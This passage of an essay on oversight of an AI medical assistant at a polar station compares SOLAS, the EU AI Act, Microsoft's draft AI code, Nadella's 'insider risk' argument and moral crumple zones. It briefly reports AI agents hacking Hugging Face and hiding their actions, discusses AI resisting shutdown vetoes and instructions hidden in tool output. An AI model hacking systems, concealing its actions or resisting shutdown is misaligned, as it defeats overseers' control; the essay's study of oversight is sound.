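On merchant ships, the person on site has much more authority. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), no one, including the owner and the operating company, may prevent the master from taking a decision that is necessary, in the master's professional judgement, for safety of life at sea. The International Safety Management Code, which SOLAS makes mandatory, gives the master "the overriding authority and the responsibility" for decisions about safety and pollution.

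The Maritime Labour Convention requires a ship without a doctor to carry a seafarer trained in medical care or first aid, and requires governments to make medical advice available by radio or satellite at all hours. The Convention does not give the doctor who provides this advice from shore the power to give orders. If the doctor recommends an evacuation by helicopter, the master still decides whether the weather and the ship's position allow it.

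This works well where the master is the better judge, but less well for choosing a drug. The master's professional judgement concerns ships, yet nothing in these provisions makes the doctor's advice on treatment binding. If the polar station copied the rule, its leader would have the final say on the clot drug, as in division (a).

The master's protection from the company may be more useful to copy. A shipping company loses money when a ship changes course for a sick seafarer, just as a navy loses part of a patrol when it evacuates a sailor. SOLAS bars the company from overruling the master to avoid that loss. An organisation that deploys an AI could likewise bar managers from overruling a stop on the grounds that it delays the work.

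### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
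- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely from faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

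These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. So no court has decided how much competence is enough.

The Act does not require the overseer to be in the same place as the system, and it has no exemption for places where no competent person is available. If an organisation covered by the Act ran the polar station, neither the doctors nor the technician could provide all the required oversight alone.

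The word "necessary" arguably means that a technician assigned to check the dose and watch for listed signs needs only the competence for that task, provided that the doctors oversee the diagnosis and the drug is not given until they have done so. A regulator might reject this reading. If no arrangement gives the system competent oversight, the organisation has to train someone, restrict what the system may do, or not use it. For a large company, a breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

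### Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's emergency brake

The AI Act regulates companies and the organisations that use their systems. Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published on 14 September 2026, sets out how its MAI models should behave. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a model must never resist correction or shutdown and must count any violation of the code as a failure. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, called the subject urgent because about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the platform Hugging Face in July and had sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

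*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Microsoft's code ranks above the deploying organisation's policies, which rank above the user's preferences. A model must fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and the model needs renewed authorisation to continue past it.

Failing is a good default only when it is safe to leave the task unfinished. If the assistant's authorisation runs out at 4 a.m. and the doctors can renew it only at 8 a.m., the authorisation has to specify what happens to the infusion pump in those four hours.

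Another clause gives files, web content and tool output no authority by default, which protects the model from instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. But a remote reviewer's reply, such as the doctors', might also reach the assistant as a file or an e-mail. Unless the station sets up a verified channel for the doctors, the assistant could treat their refusal as information rather than as an instruction.

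The draft code describes intended behaviour and does not guarantee it. Microsoft was not yet using it for training in September, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, and does not change anyone's legal duties.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), relied less on the model's good behaviour. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, published that October, he argued that companies should treat advanced models like powerful employees, who can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He said the controls on what a model can access and do should sit outside it, and no model should check its own work. He also wanted an authorised person to always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task.

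In the off-switch models, an overconfident AI has the least reason to accept a veto. Outside controls address this weakness, but they can fail, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September. Nadella also doesn't specify who counts as authorised. If the station's operator authorises only its engineers, the technician beside the pump can't stop the AI. Even if she were authorised, she would still need to know when to stop it.

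The rules differ in what they allow when the senior person is unreachable, but nearly all assume that someone present has relevant training.

| Rule | What may happen without the senior person | What the person present must be able to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Order required to fire | No launch | Whether an order is genuine |
| Letter of last resort | The commander follows the letter | Whether Britain has suffered an attack |
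| SOLAS and the safety management code | The master decides | What the safety of the ship and the people aboard requires |
| EU AI Act | The assigned overseer may override or stop the system | Whether the output is right |
| Microsoft's draft code | The model works until its stopping condition | Not specified |

### Blame for the nearest human

An overseer with authority but little understanding may be blamed for failures she could not have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator is held responsible despite having had limited control, which protects the technological system and its makers.

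Elish's evidence comes mainly from two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had seldom practised, and they stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people aboard. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on the operators' and pilots' errors and gave too little weight to the design that had made those errors likely.

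A more recent case fits the argument only in part. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but failed to identify her correctly, and Uber had set emergency braking to be off whenever the software was driving. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's supervision of its safety drivers. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road.

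Case studies like these cannot show how often blame is misplaced, but experiments offer some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge accidents in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, but when both did, people blamed the machine less than the human. The participants judged short written stories, whereas courts hear far more evidence.

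The usual reply is that somebody must still be responsible. If an organisation can blame the AI for every failure, it has less reason to prevent the next one, and an injured patient has nobody to hold to account. Shared responsibility can leave everyone waiting for someone else to act, as may have happened beside the escalator near Boston. Nadella also argues that companies cannot outsource responsibility for what AI does on their behalf. But The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) objects that this leaves the cost and liability with Microsoft's customers.

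The reply is sound, but it does not require the responsible person to be the nearest one. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight are also a reasonable test of blame. Someone who lacked the knowledge to recognise an error, or the power to prevent it, should not be held responsible in the same way as an overseer who had both. In the cook's case, the doctors who wrote a standing order could be held responsible for its conditions, the manufacturer for the assistant's design, and the station's operator for sending a crew without a competent overseer.

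### A power to stop without a duty to judge

The technician could have the power to stop the assistant without being responsible for deciding whether its diagnosis is right. Nobody could then blame her for failing to notice a mistake that only a cardiologist would recognise. This would remove much of the conflict, because her authority would no longer imply knowledge she does not have.

She could still face some blame. If she let the treatment continue and the cook died, his family could ask why she had not pressed the button. She therefore needs protection whether or not she stops the treatment. But complete protection would let her ignore an obvious overdose, so she should remain answerable for the limited tasks she is trained to do, such as checking the dose and reporting the signs on the doctors' list.

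Existing law is only a partial model. The International Labour Organization's Occupational Safety and Health Convention of 1981 protects workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their own life or health. But the technician would be acting on a danger to someone else, and might have only a vague doubt as a reason.

Jurors might also judge the technician more harshly for rejecting the AI assistant's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the physician less harshly for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. Physicians have a duty to exercise their own judgment, so a written statement that the technician has no such duty might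 change the result. Without that statement, she could reasonably conclude that agreeing with the assistant is safest for her.

Protection from blame could lead to too many stops, which would do more harm than good if the assistant is usually right. The doctors could reduce this danger by deciding beforehand what each stop does, so that pressing the button starts a holding action instead of switching everything off. They could then review her stops to improve the rules and her training, but not to punish her.

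A fair review also needs a record of what the technician saw, what the assistant asked her and when the doctors' messages arrived. Nadella wants every meaningful action by a model to leave tamper-proof evidence. At the station, the operator and the manufacturer both have an interest in blaming the technician, so someone independent of them should hold a copy of the record.
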